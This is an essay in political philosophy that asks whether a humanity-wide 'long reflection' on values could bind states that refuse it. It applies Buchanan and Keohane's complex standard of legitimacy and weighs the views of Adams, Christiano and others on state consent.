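# Legitimacy standards for global institutions, applied to a humanity-wide reflection on values

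## The proposed reflection and the states that might refuse it

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking any large-scale, irreversible action. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill named the idea, and his colleague Toby Ord made it one stage of a "grand strategy for humanity". In both versions, the reflection comes after advanced artificial intelligence and other dangerous technologies have arrived and people have made them safe, but before any choice that would fix the course of the future, such as settling other stars.

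Some governments would not want such a reflection, or would want it on other terms, and at least some of its rules would achieve little unless those governments followed them too. Whether anyone could have the right to make such rules is a question of legitimacy, which means the right to rule, not just the power to do so. In 2006 Allen Buchanan, a political philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, proposed a test of legitimacy for global institutions called the complex standard. They had bodies like the World Trade Organization in mind and did not apply the test to a humanity-wide reflection.

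### The long reflection and viatopia

*What is existential security*, a commentary on passages from Ord's book, lists the three phases of his strategy: reach existential security, hold the long reflection, then achieve humanity's potential. Existential security is a state in which the risk of extinction, or of some equally permanent ruin, is low and stays low. At a steady risk of one in a thousand per year, the chance of getting through ten thousand years is about one in 22,000, so a society that meant to reflect for a long time would first have to push the yearly risk far below one in a thousand.

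Ord explained the order of the phases to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, by imagining humanity as a single agent. The agent would put out the fires in its house, install alarms and sprinklers, decide how best to use what it had, and only then use it. It would take its time over the decision because it might not get a chance to revise it. In Ord's view, a civilisation that follows a poor path for millions of years, and could turn back at any point, has failed to achieve its potential but has not suffered a catastrophe. But in *The Precipice* (2020) he puts an intact civilisation locked permanently into a terrible form in the same category as extinction.

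The reflection is supposed to end in a final answer about which future would be best. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the idea, quotes Ord's explanation of what would count as a final answer. It may be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or else the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they would not converge, the aim is the best conciliation between the remaining perspectives. Ord guessed that the reflection would be worth spending centuries or more on.

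MacAskill had earlier spoken of a much longer reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which he imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, with extinction risk near zero and no space settlement in the meantime. His reason was that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. Aristotle thought about ethics as hard as anyone and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects that people today hold views about as bad without noticing. He therefore wanted to lock in as little as possible, including any single method of moral philosophy. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would still judge what is right and wrong, or hand over that judgement only gradually.

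The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year. Ord estimates the annual loss at about one part in five billion. At that rate, waiting ten thousand years would lose two parts in a million of what humanity could ever reach, which is almost nothing for the whole species over all time. But a government that has a technological lead now and expects to lose it will also weigh its own loss of advantage during the delay.

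MacAskill restated the idea in *Viatopia* (January 2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain). Viatopia is his word for an intermediate state in which society has not settled on its destination but is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible. The long reflection is now one proposal for what viatopia might look like. MacAskill's provisional list of ingredients includes very low catastrophic risk, open options, deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

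The notes to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, define a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The notes also mention a possible alternative to the reflection, taken from Robert Nozick, in which many communities pursue different ideals, people can leave as they wish, and no community may impose its vision on another. MacAskill also drops the old timescale there, since superintelligence could supply so much thinking that the reflection might not need to last very long in calendar time. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by another Forethought writer, gives a rough estimate that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

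The shorter version, a pause of five years rather than five centuries, would be a much smaller commitment for a reluctant government. But machines would largely conduct the argument, and with only five years to follow it, the government would have to trust whoever built them and would have little time to find out whether it should.

### Why the proposal needs authority

Refusals threaten the reflection more than they would an ordinary seminar, because states that decline to take part can settle the questions under discussion while everyone else is still deliberating.

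In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill describes how a country or company that reached the solar system's resources first could turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent material one, and outgrow everyone else without using force. Nobody owns most of those resources, and the sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the world will end up with "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs the resources holds them indefinitely. A head start beyond the solar system would be even harder to reverse, because a probe that leaves early and fast enough can't be caught by anything people send after it.

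A liberal state, as well as a dictatorship, could close off everyone's options. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeWord*, researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether Washington could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. Beijing might reasonably decline to stake its future on that expectation, and from its perspective the rules would need to bind the United States first.

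Ord's picture of humanity as a single agent leaves all this out. He more or less conceded this when he told Wiblin and colleagues that people may come to fight fiercely over these choices once they can act on them. *Reading List Preview* asks who "we" are and offers the Renaissance as a comparison. A fairly small group of artists and thinkers made the Renaissance, and most people alive at the time had no part in it, yet later generations remember the age by it. A reflection could likewise pass for humanity's decision when only some of humanity had made it. *For A Deep Reflection* uses the same "we" when it claims that we should not permit private actors to transform the universe through unplanned decisions. But only an authority can permit or forbid such things, and no authority over them exists.

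Agreement between governments might secure much of what the reflection needs. MacAskill thinks that most leaders, American and Chinese alike, would rather slow a very rapid transition than risk their position on it, and that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommends a similar course in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also involves more transparency from AI laboratories and a wider spread of power across companies and countries.

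A government that agrees out of self-interest, though, will keep its word only while the agreement serves that interest, and a long reflection would have to survive changes in leaders and circumstances. A bargain between the two strongest powers also gives the other 190 or so states little reason to respect it. Enforcement could make states comply, but it would somewhat restrict the open debate that the reflection is for. With or without enforcement, someone would be making rules for states that had not chosen them.

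### What the reflection would ask of a state

Ord's and MacAskill's accounts imply four demands on governments, though neither of them lists such duties. A state could accept some of these demands and refuse the rest.

The mildest is to take part, which means sending people into the deliberation and letting their arguments count. Even this can constrain a government. MacAskill includes sortition, the choice of participants by lot, among the better methods of collective decision-making. A government that agreed to it would have to let citizens it had not picked, and might not like, speak for the country.

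A state would also have to refrain from irreversible acts during the deliberation. MacAskill suggests that new space treaties or national laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. A state that accepted such a restriction would keep its laws, faith and form of government, and would give up only one kind of action, which no state can yet perform at any significant scale.

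Opening up intrudes further into a country's own affairs. People cannot weigh values they have never heard of, or speak freely under threat, so the reflection would need a state to let in outside information and let its people answer safely. Communication tools that censors cannot easily block would be one way to do this. MacAskill proposes such tools, but to support resistance inside autocracies and stop these regimes from using AI to entrench themselves. A government that relies on censorship is unlikely to care which purpose the tools are meant to serve.

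States might also object to having to carry out the reflection's conclusions. For example, participants might conclude that digital minds should have the same rights as humans, including the vote. MacAskill takes no position on this, but points out that such minds could multiply until they held almost all the votes and determined the course of society. A state that carried out this conclusion would be giving a new electorate control of its government.

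These demands differ in how much they depend on everyone's compliance. If a few societies were absent or closed, the deliberation would be poorer and have a weaker claim to represent humanity, but it could continue. A single capable state that refused to hold off could end it. Carrying out the conclusions falls between these two, because the compliance needed depends on the conclusion. A rule for dividing up distant galaxies would need every spacefaring power to comply, while a finding about friendship or art would need no enforcement.

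### Non-liberal, non-democratic and rights-violating states

It is tempting to picture the refusing state as a tyranny. That runs together three properties which can occur separately.

Herr (2009), in *Democracy in Decent Nonliberal Nations*, rejects the assumption that liberal democracy is the only true or justifiable kind. Herr calls a nation non-liberal when a large majority of its members see themselves as responsible members of their groups, rather than as unattached individuals with the final say over how to live, and put some idea of the common good ahead of individual freedom. Herr argues that participatory politics in such nations is both feasible and morally justifiable.

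One of Herr's examples is South Korea, where Confucian values remain pervasive in daily life. South Korea shows that elections can coexist with a non-liberal culture, but it is a weaker example of a non-liberal state because its constitution guarantees individual rights. The public order is what matters for the reflection, since a state would accept or refuse it through its laws and institutions.

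Whether a state respects basic rights is also separate from whether it holds elections or has a liberal constitution. Herr borrows John Rawls's account of a "decent" people, which has no aggressive aims abroad. Its legal system secures a special class of urgent human rights and imposes genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory, and its judges sincerely apply a shared idea of the common good. A people can meet all these conditions without holding an election. Under British rule, Hong Kong's residents had wide civil liberties for decades but could not choose their government. A government with a liberal constitution and fair elections can still torture prisoners.

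Three imagined test states each have a different combination of the properties. In the first, an unelected religious establishment governs. It consults every community before making law, lets minorities worship, and respects basic rights. In the second, voters choose and dismiss their governments, and they vote for a public order built around family, faith and duty. The state also respects basic rights. The third is a dictatorship whose ruler stays in power through killings and imprisonment without trial.

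| Test state | Liberal public order | Elected government | Respects basic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultative religious state | No | No | Yes |
| Non-liberal democracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship | No | No | No |

All three states are non-liberal, but they differ in most of the ways that matter here. The complex standard concerns democracy and basic rights, and being liberal is not itself a requirement. Whether a real state could match the first description is open to dispute. Herr cites theorists who doubt it, including Buchanan, and quotes a charge from Buchanan's article on Rawls that such societies deprive women of rights to education and equal opportunity in employment.

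### What a state might be rejecting

A state may refuse the reflection because it objects to one of the conclusions, while still thinking the process was fair. Liberal states could do this as readily as any other. The United States, for example, could easily refuse to give digital minds the vote. Ord's scheme partly provides for such cases by falling back on conciliation where disagreement persists, and *Reading List Preview* reports a note in the book about deals between worldviews, even deals that divide the galaxies between them.

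An objection to the rules of the procedure is harder to resolve by offering a state benefits. Somebody has to decide who speaks, how to count votes and what makes one argument better than another. The second test state might welcome the deliberation but insist that families or congregations take part as units, when the organisers wanted people to take part as individuals. People also disagree about how to reason. *Reading List Preview* observes that some people give most weight to the evidence of the senses, others also count intuitions as evidence, and for others a single idea or experience can override everything else. MacAskill hoped to avoid committing to any one moral method, and perhaps he can at the level of general aims, but a procedure in which the better arguments win still needs a standard for judging them.

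The most radical ground for refusal is that ultimate values are not open to revision. In the liberal theory that Herr examines, a person has the capacity to form, revise and pursue a system of ends. Under the proposed reflection, humanity as a whole would have a similar capacity. A communitarian might find this collective version easier to accept than the individual one, but the rulers of the first test state would still object if they believe that God has settled the ultimate ends and that no human body, however large, has the standing to reopen them. Conciliation would not help much either, because to bargain for a share of the future on behalf of revealed law, they would first have to let it be treated as one perspective among others.

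It would be wrong to assume that every non-liberal state holds this belief. Herr stresses that members of non-liberal nations disagree about their own culture and how to change it, and many citizens of liberal democracies think that God has fixed right and wrong. The dictator in the third state may not hold this belief and may refuse only because he sees a threat to his power, whatever he says about tradition. Participants in the reflection would have to distinguish refusals based on this belief from refusals like his, and they might judge poorly. *Reading List Preview* warns that people who have reflected at length may come to think that anyone who still disagrees has not reflected enough, and lose sympathy with them.

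A state could therefore respect its people's basic rights, threaten none of its neighbours, and still sincerely reject the reflection's premise. If the reflection met Buchanan and Keohane's standard, could it bind such a state anyway, and if so, to which of the four demands?

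## The right to rule and the complex standard

Whether the reflection could bind a state that rejects it depends partly on what "binding" means. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) use a weaker sense of binding than most people would expect.

Legitimacy is the right to rule. An institution rules, in the sense used here, when it issues rules and tries to secure compliance by attaching disadvantages to breaking them, benefits to following them, or both. To have this right, the people who run the institution need a moral justification for making the rules and pressing others to follow them. The people or states subject to the rules must also have moral reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere with others who do. For example, a charity may be justified in publishing a code of conduct for shipping companies and praising those that follow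 it. But the companies have no reason to follow the code merely because the charity wrote it, so the charity has no right to rule them.

The complex standard was meant for the World Trade Organization and bodies like the International Monetary Fund, the UN Security Council and the climate regime built around the Kyoto Protocol. Like governments, these bodies issue rules and attach serious consequences to them. Unlike governments, they do not claim a monopoly of force over a territory, and they need the consent of states for their design and major actions. A reflection would be ruling if it banned launches beyond the solar system and barred any state that broke the ban from trade in advanced technology, but not if it only hosted discussions.

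### Reasons that do not depend on the rule's merits

Legitimacy gives people content-independent reasons, which hold whether or not a particular rule is a good one. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow all of them, including any she thinks useless. If she followed only the ones she approved of, she would be acting on her own judgement and the club would have no authority over her.

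Such a reason need not be decisive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the other reasons a person had. Buchanan and Keohane ask people only to treat the rules as "presumptively binding", so a strong enough opposing reason can override them.

Unlike the club member, a state that wants nothing to do with the reflection has made no promise, but their argument does not depend on one. A legitimate institution supplies goods that people could not easily get without it, and it can supply them only if people coordinate. Coordination is too burdensome unless people treat the fact that the institution issued a rule as a reason to comply. On their account, an institution that also avoids serious injustice and meets the rest of the complex standard therefore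 has the right to rule and is not merely useful.

This argument starts from a good that the institution provides, so it will be stronger for some demands than for others. The rulers of the religious test state may see no good in reopening the question of what life is for, but a great deal in preventing a scramble to claim the stars.

### Belief, legality, self-interest and justice

Belief in legitimacy is a fact about opinion, and the sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people accept a political order because it has been there a long time, because they have faith in its rulers, or because they trust its legality. A reflection could win acceptance through clever publicity while its organisers quietly picked the winning arguments, and a scrupulous one could fail to be accepted. Buchanan and Keohane point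 out that when people argue about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they are not arguing about what anyone believes. Opinion still matters in practice, because an institution that depends on cooperation can do little once most people decide it has no right to ask for it.

An institution is legal if states set it up by the recognised procedures of international law. The authors deny that legality is enough for legitimacy, since many of the governments that sign treaties abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. They also do not think that every government must sign.

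Drivers keep to one side of the road out of self-interest. Once the rule exists and the police punish violations, nearly everyone gains by complying, and hardly anyone minds which side it is, so no question of legitimacy arises. The question does arise when everyone would gain from having some institution but people care which one they get. A government can even have self-interested reasons to treat all of an institution's rules as binding, if it would do worse by deciding case by case, but it still makes sense to ask whether the institution has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that moral support may be more stable than support based on self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats lose credibility.

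Justice is a more demanding standard than legitimacy. In his lecture *Governance and Legitimacy*, Keohane (2007) calls justice an ideal and legitimacy a threshold. People disagree too much about what justice requires to make it their shared condition for supporting an institution. Even if they agreed, progress towards justice depends on working institutions, which would fail if everyone waited for them to be perfect before supporting them. A reflection on values gives a further reason to separate the two standards, because its participants would discuss what justice requires. If only a just institution could host the reflection, they would have to settle part of that question before they began.

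### A weaker right than the one philosophers ascribe to states

In a note to their article, Buchanan and Keohane list what philosophers usually include in the legitimacy of a state. Its subjects have a moral obligation to comply with all its rules, regardless of their content. The state may use force to make them comply and to keep other actors from operating in its domain. Buchanan and Keohane think this conception is too strong for global institutions, which mostly have no coercive power and do not claim so much authority. They doubt that it is the only suitable conception even for states.

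Under the weaker right, a state facing the reflection would have a reason to keep each rule but might, all things considered, have a better reason to break one. The right to rule would not by itself permit anyone to invade it. The organisers also could not insist that theirs be the only reflection, so the religious state could hold its own, with its own scholars and rules of argument. A second reflection would do little harm to a search for the best values and might help it. Two authorities over space launches would cause much more trouble, because a launch that one allowed would defeat the other's ban.

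Some philosophers separate the permission to rule from the claim to obedience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view. Ronald Dworkin thought that a state might be permitted to issue commands that its citizens had no obligation to obey. William Edmundson argues that legitimacy justifies the state in issuing directives, but that a duty to obey them arises only if further conditions hold. Arthur Applbaum holds that a legitimate authority has the power to change people's moral position, which makes them liable to the change but does not automatically give them a duty. On a view like his, a legitimate body might cancel a state's claim to an asteroid, and the state would lose the claim without having disobeyed anything. John Simmons, by contrast, treats the claim to obedience as part of legitimacy, but he thinks a state gets it only from people who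 have actually consented, which makes it very hard to earn.

If legitimacy were only a permission to rule, the organisers of the reflection could announce a ban on launches, but a state that ignored it would do no wrong. A state that refused the ban would also owe nothing if legitimacy required its actual consent. Buchanan and Keohane's definition falls between these two standards, but it is loose. It says that people have reasons to follow the rules "and/or" not to interfere with others who follow them. A state that sends out its own probes makes other states' restraint pointless without stopping them from complying. A ban on launches would therefore need to give states a reason to comply, which is the stronger part of the definition.

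### What a rule can demand

A rule gives people a reason to act, and they can follow it even if they think it foolish. Raz likewise describes an authority's directives as reasons for action. But people cannot adopt a belief just because they are told to. A driver who thinks the speed limit is too low can still obey it, but an order to believe that the limit is right gives her no evidence that it is. Experts do change what people believe, but they do it by giving people grounds for trusting them.

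Of the four demands, refraining from irreversible acts is the best suited to being a rule. A government can comply, for example by not launching rockets, even if it thinks the whole reflection is a mistake.

Taking part involves both conduct and attitude. A rule can require a state to send delegates chosen by lot, answer objections in public and publish its reasons, but it cannot require anyone to listen with an open mind. Opening up mostly involves conduct, since the government has to stop blocking information and not punish speakers. No rule could oblige citizens to find the foreign arguments convincing. Still, people who hear new arguments sometimes change their minds, and a government that fears this will still worry even though no rule requires it.

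Each conclusion has to be considered separately. If the reflection decided that digital minds should vote, a legislature could grant them the vote even if none of its members believed they were conscious. If the reflection reached a conclusion about friendship, the organisers could at most order governments to profess it. That would undermine their own work, because agreement given under orders is not evidence of where ideal reflection would lead.

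So a state could meet a good part of the four demands without giving up its creed, provided that the organisers draft the rules carefully. They need to take care because an act can express a belief. The rulers of the religious state would consider it a denial of the faith to sign a treaty whose preamble declares all ultimate values open to revision, even if the treaty required only restraint in space. They might accept the same restraint without the preamble.

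### What judgements of legitimacy are for

Buchanan and Keohane base their definition of legitimacy on what people use the concept for. Global institutions help states coordinate, but states first have to coordinate on which institution to support. They may all agree that any of several possible trade regulators would be better than none, yet back different ones because their interests and moral views differ. If each state insisted on the institution it thought best, none would get enough support.

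A judgement of legitimacy is meant to let people say that an institution deserves support even though it is not the one they would have designed, and to give them moral grounds for saying so. People can also use the standard to criticise an institution, and may withdraw support from one that falls below it until it reforms or a better one replaces it. If an institution is legitimate but flawed, people should try to reform it rather than reject it outright. This works only if people who disagree about how to design institutions still agree, more or less, on what sorts of moral consideration count. The non-liberal democracy may well share that much with its liberal neighbours, but it is less clear that the religious state does.

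People also need to be able to tell which institutions are legitimate. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that they sometimes cannot, because injustice can defeat legitimacy and can be hard to detect. Buchanan and Keohane partly anticipate the problem by treating an institution's openness to outsiders as a proxy for qualities that outsiders cannot check directly.

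Adams (2022) raises a different objection in *The Concept of Legitimacy*, denying that disagreement about justice is what makes the concept necessary. Rules never settle every detail of their own application, so the people who apply them have discretion, and an institution can drift far from its purpose while following its procedures. People therefore need a minimal test for when it has become too poor an example of its kind to keep treating as one. They would need this test even if they all agreed about justice. If the reflection succeeded and everyone came to share its values, some institution would still have to carry out the conclusions, and everyone else would still need a way to tell when it had drifted from its purpose.

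### Adams's narrower account

An earlier article, N. P. Adams's *Institutional Legitimacy*, accepts the coordinating role but draws a much narrower conclusion from it. Adams argues that the more legitimacy commits people to, the more they will argue about who has it, so the concept should cover only what institutions need to operate. For Adams, this is a right to function without coercive interference.

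An institution's right to rule derives from its members, who are free to associate and to accept common norms. It forfeits that right by violating rights seriously enough, but not by committing just any wrong. The Ku Klux Klan has forfeited it through violence, but in Adams's view a golf club with a racist membership policy has not, though it deserves condemnation and protest. An institution that is uniquely necessary for a morally required goal has more leeway than a club. But one that forces people to comply must meet a much stricter test, and must at least be necessary for such a goal.

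On this account, a peaceful reflection would easily be legitimate, and a state would be wrong to break it up by force. Religious leaders have similar protection. They may claim moral authority over all of humanity without violating anyone's rights, as long as they don't force people to obey. The clergy who govern the religious test state use force, as every government does, so their state has to pass the stricter test. A reflection that enforced a ban on launches would have to pass it too.

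Adams also imagines a purely advisory body whose advice nearly everyone chooses to follow. If it advises women not to work outside the home, employers will turn away the few women who ignore it, and schools will have little to offer them. The body has commanded nothing, but its legitimacy is in question because its advice affects people's rights. A standard that covers this case has an advantage over a definition that starts from ruling. Organisers of a very influential reflection could not avoid the question of legitimacy by saying that they only publish findings.

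The narrower account does less well with states that refuse to comply. Adams allows that someone may have a duty to join an institution, but says the duty would come from justice, not from the institution's legitimacy. Adams thinks non-interference is enough for a legitimate state because most of its citizens support it anyway. A state can survive a good deal of lawbreaking, but a single capable state that refused to comply might be enough to defeat a ban on launches. To show that this state ought to hold off, the organisers would have to argue that justice requires it, and the appeal to legitimacy was supposed to avoid disagreement about justice. Buchanan and Keohane's broader definition is more useful here because it at least allows that a state could have a reason to comply with a legitimate body before that disagreement is settled.

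### The complex standard

A definition of the right to rule does not settle who has it. Before they propose a test, Buchanan and Keohane set six requirements for any standard of legitimacy for global institutions:

1. It must give people a reasonable public basis for supporting institutions together, on moral grounds they can recognise despite lasting disagreement, especially about justice.
2. It must keep legitimacy distinct from justice without counting extremely unjust institutions as legitimate.
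3. It must treat the ongoing consent of democratic states as presumptively necessary, but not as sufficient.
4. It must promote the values behind the demand for democracy without requiring a global democracy.
5. It must allow for the fact that the goals of these institutions, and not just their methods, may and should change.
6. It must deal with two weaknesses of democratic control, which are that officials decide a great deal without asking voters and that democracies tend to neglect the legitimate interests of foreigners.

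Under the democratic consent requirement, the non-liberal democracy's consent counts but the religious state's does not, because people in the religious state cannot vote their rulers out.

The complex standard has three parts, which are meant to meet these requirements. First, an institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Second, it should satisfy three substantive criteria. Minimal moral acceptability rules out persistent violations of the least controversial human rights. Comparative benefit depends on whether a feasible alternative would do significantly better. Institutional integrity rules out a gross mismatch between what an institution professes and what it does. Third, the institution should have epistemic virtues, which let outsiders find out how it performs and challenge both its goals and the terms on which it is held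 accountable. These virtues depend partly on the outsiders, since an institution can publish everything and still fall short if no independent groups exist to check the information and pass it on.

Buchanan and Keohane call the substantive criteria presumptive, meaning that an institution might fail one or two of them and still be legitimate if no feasible alternative existed, the consequences of doing without it were bad enough, and it was able and willing to improve. They also use Rawls's term "counting principles" for the criteria, because an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it satisfies and the more fully it does so. Some criteria matter more than others. An institution that lacks integrity but gives important protection to human rights may still be legitimate, but one that abuses human rights cannot make up for it by liberalising trade.

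Keohane was stricter a year later, in a lecture that adapted the standard for countries with weak governments. He made moral acceptability and comparative benefit indispensable, and treated integrity and epistemic quality as matters of degree. He also left the consent of democratic states off his list of criteria. The lecture openly started from liberal democratic theory, and the political scientist Fritz Scharpf objected in a reply that this approach would leave non-Western regimes non-legitimate however well they governed. But Scharpf thought we may judge global institutions by our own standards, because they claim authority over us. A non-liberal state could use the same argument to judge the reflection by its own standards.

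Counting principles also leave it unclear how strong a claim an institution needs to be legitimate. They can show that one institution has a stronger claim than another, but a government deciding whether to launch needs to know whether the ban binds it. Keohane calls legitimacy a threshold but does not say how high it is. Adams treats legitimacy as all or nothing, with institutions differing in how much more wrong they could do before losing their right to function.

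Buchanan and Keohane offered their standard only "for the time being", because global institutions were new and people had barely begun to think about justice on a global scale. Both expected to ask more of these institutions as the scope of human rights became clearer. A reflection that ran for centuries, or packed centuries of thought into a few years, could also change people's views about legitimacy. A state that accepted the reflection's authority at the start could not be sure what would count as legitimate authority by the end, so it might reasonably ask for a veto before agreeing to anything.

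## State consent and the refusal to give every state a veto

A state that asks for a veto before joining the reflection wants roughly what international law already offers. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so a government that disliked the reflection could refuse to sign. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution can have the right to rule without every state's agreement. Their argument works well against giving dictators a veto, but less well against giving one to governments that respect their people's rights without holding elections.

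### The case for requiring consent

Buchanan and Keohane reject what they call the International Legal Pedigree View, which holds that legality, which comes from state consent, is necessary and sufficient for legitimacy. Under a more sophisticated version, states would reaffirm their consent periodically, since they have an interest in checking that the institution does its job.

*State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (Besson 2016) recounts how judges in the 1920s used consent to explain how a state could be sovereign and still have obligations. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the right to enter into agreements is itself part of sovereignty. Four years later, in the *Lotus* case, it held that the rules binding states come from their own free will. Lawyers recognise exceptions, mainly *jus cogens*, a small set of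 norms, such as the ban on torture, that no treaty can override.

### Why a dictator's signature counts for little

Buchanan and Keohane argue that undemocratic governments that systematically violate human rights can't make a global institution legitimate by consenting to it, because those governments have no legitimacy themselves. When the dictator in the third test state signs a treaty, he commits people who never authorised him and whom he may imprison if they object.

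This shows that consent is not sufficient. Buchanan and Keohane go further and argue that, once people stop treating every government as worthy of respect, it is hard to see why state consent should even be necessary. But even if a dictator's consent adds nothing to an institution's legitimacy, it does not follow that outsiders may make rules for his subjects without consulting them, just as the dictator failed to.

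Buchanan and Keohane also consider a practical argument for requiring consent, one that does not assume tyrannies deserve respect: consent stops strong states from using global institutions to exploit weak ones. They reply that this protection does not justify requiring unanimity, which would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies" over any institution, however valuable. They add that weak states form the majority in multilateral institutions, and generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating them.

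The word "veto" fits only one version of the consent requirement. If an institution needs every state's consent before it can rule anyone, a single tyrant can block it for the whole world. If each state's consent is needed only to bind that state, a tyrant can exempt his own state but cannot stop the others. This difference matters a great deal for a discussion of values, which the other states could hold without him. It matters very little for a ban on launches beyond the solar system, because one exempt state with the ability to launch could defeat the ban.

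### Consent as a shield

Johan Karlsson Schaffer thinks Buchanan and Keohane attack a straw man. In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010), he points out that a rule of universal consent makes real demands on states, because a government that accepts it must not treat any institution that overrides other states' refusals as legitimate. People have traditionally defended the rule as protection against the kind of politics Thucydides described at Melos, where the Athenians told a small island that the strong do what they can.

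The UN might not exist, or be able to enforce its decisions, without its explicit commitment to state consent. Some of the benefits that Buchanan and Keohane want from global institutions may therefore depend on a principle they reject. Someone can also treat states as moral agents without respecting all of them. For example, human rights campaigners blame governments for torture, which makes sense only if governments can be responsible for their actions.

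Karlsson Schaffer also doubts that weak states are always better off inside institutions, many of which do not represent them equally. The same doubt applies to the reflection. If the United States and China designed it, a small country without rockets might have no bargaining power except to refuse to call the result humanity's decision.

In a dictatorship, though, requiring state consent protects the ruler, who may be a greater danger to the population than any foreign power. The requirement therefore protects weak governments more reliably than weak peoples. It also doesn't tell legitimate states how to deal with illegitimate ones, which Karlsson Schaffer considers a serious omission. If the dictator could launch probes, the organisers would have to negotiate with him whether or not his signature conferred legitimacy.

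### Why Buchanan and Keohane keep the consent of democracies

An institution that imposed its rules on a democratic state without its consent would seem to violate that people's right to govern itself. Buchanan and Keohane take this concern seriously, but they do not think the right is absolute. A majority that persecutes a minority cannot escape sanctions on the grounds that it voted for the persecution. Their standard therefore requires consent only from democracies that respect rights.

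Even these states have no individual veto. A few may prefer isolation, as Switzerland did when it stayed out of the UN until 2002. A democracy might also be fighting an unjust war, and its opposition would hardly discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars. For these reasons, Buchanan and Keohane treat democratic consent as a strong presumption rather than a strict condition.

They leave open how to secure ongoing consent, but suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the founding treaty. If the reflection lasted for centuries, each generation of voters could then reconsider it. If it lasted five years, many electorates would vote only once during that time, and perhaps on other issues.

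Democratic consent is not sufficient for legitimacy, for three reasons. First, weak democracies often have little choice but to consent. Staying out of the World Trade Organization, for example, would disadvantage them so much that joining is hardly voluntary, and consent is usually thought to confer legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary. Second, global institutions add steps between voters and officials, which weakens voters' already limited control. Third, many of the people an institution affects live outside democracies. Democracies tend to be richer and more powerful, so an institution accountable only to them may harm the world's poorest people.

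Karlsson Schaffer asks why anyone should require democratic consent if it is so often forced or nominal. He thinks Buchanan and Keohane would have to show that the other parts of their standard repair these defects, and that they have not shown this.

Pressure on states to agree makes their agreement less informative, but it can make refusal more informative. If states that refused to sign were barred from the reflection and lost access to advanced technology, a poor democracy's signature would be little evidence of what its people thought of the reflection. Its refusal would suggest a serious objection, because it would be giving up that access. Widespread refusal can therefore reasonably count against an institution even if widespread agreement is not enough to make it legitimate. However, the distance between voters and officials still makes both agreement and refusal hard to interpret.

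His question about weighing is harder to answer. Buchanan and Keohane do not say whether India and Iceland should count equally, though India has more than three thousand times as many people. They also do not say whether a better democracy should count for more than a worse one, or what follows when democracies disagree. A rule that treats all states as equals avoids these questions but ignores population. If most democracies accepted a launch ban but India and the United States refused, the ban would have democratic consent if each state counted equally, but might not if states were weighted by population.

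### Christiano's right to refuse with reasons

Some philosophers keep state consent but try to remove its defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* treats this as one of two middle positions. The other is to judge institutions by how well they perform their functions.

Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, defends state consent because states are still by far the best means people have of holding large-scale power to account. Independent organisations can help, but they do not make the decisions. He rejects majority voting among states partly because it ignores their populations and could impose unworkable laws on societies that have spent centuries building their own.

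He would change the traditional doctrine in four ways. The consenting states must be highly representative of their people. Experts may help make the rules, provided they pursue aims the states have set. Negotiations must be fair, which means free of force, fraud, and pressure from great differences in wealth and military power. The last change concerns agreements that pursue what he calls morally mandatory aims. These are peace and security, protection from serious and widespread human rights violations, avoidance of environmental catastrophe, relief of severe poverty, and a decent system of trade.

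Christiano holds that a state may refuse to join such an agreement only if it gives an adequate explanation. The explanation can be wrong, as long as reasonable people could disagree about it. The state may refuse because joining would place a crushing or severely unfair burden on it. But it may not reject what nearly all scientists accept, leave the work to others, or insist on a rival scheme that would wreck the common one. Christiano allows some refusals because nobody knows exactly how to achieve the aims, and states can learn by trying different methods. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he adds that the state must propose a feasible alternative. If its refusal fails these tests, other states may pressure it and in some cases coerce it.

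Finding out what is ultimately valuable is not among these aims, so by Christiano's reasoning, a representative state could probably stay out of the discussion without giving a reason. But if a scramble for other solar systems would threaten peace, a state that rejected a launch ban would need to argue that the ban would not work or that another arrangement would work better. Saying that God has already settled the ultimate ends would not be enough, because that has no bearing on whether the ban would keep the peace.

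### Besson's exception for democracies

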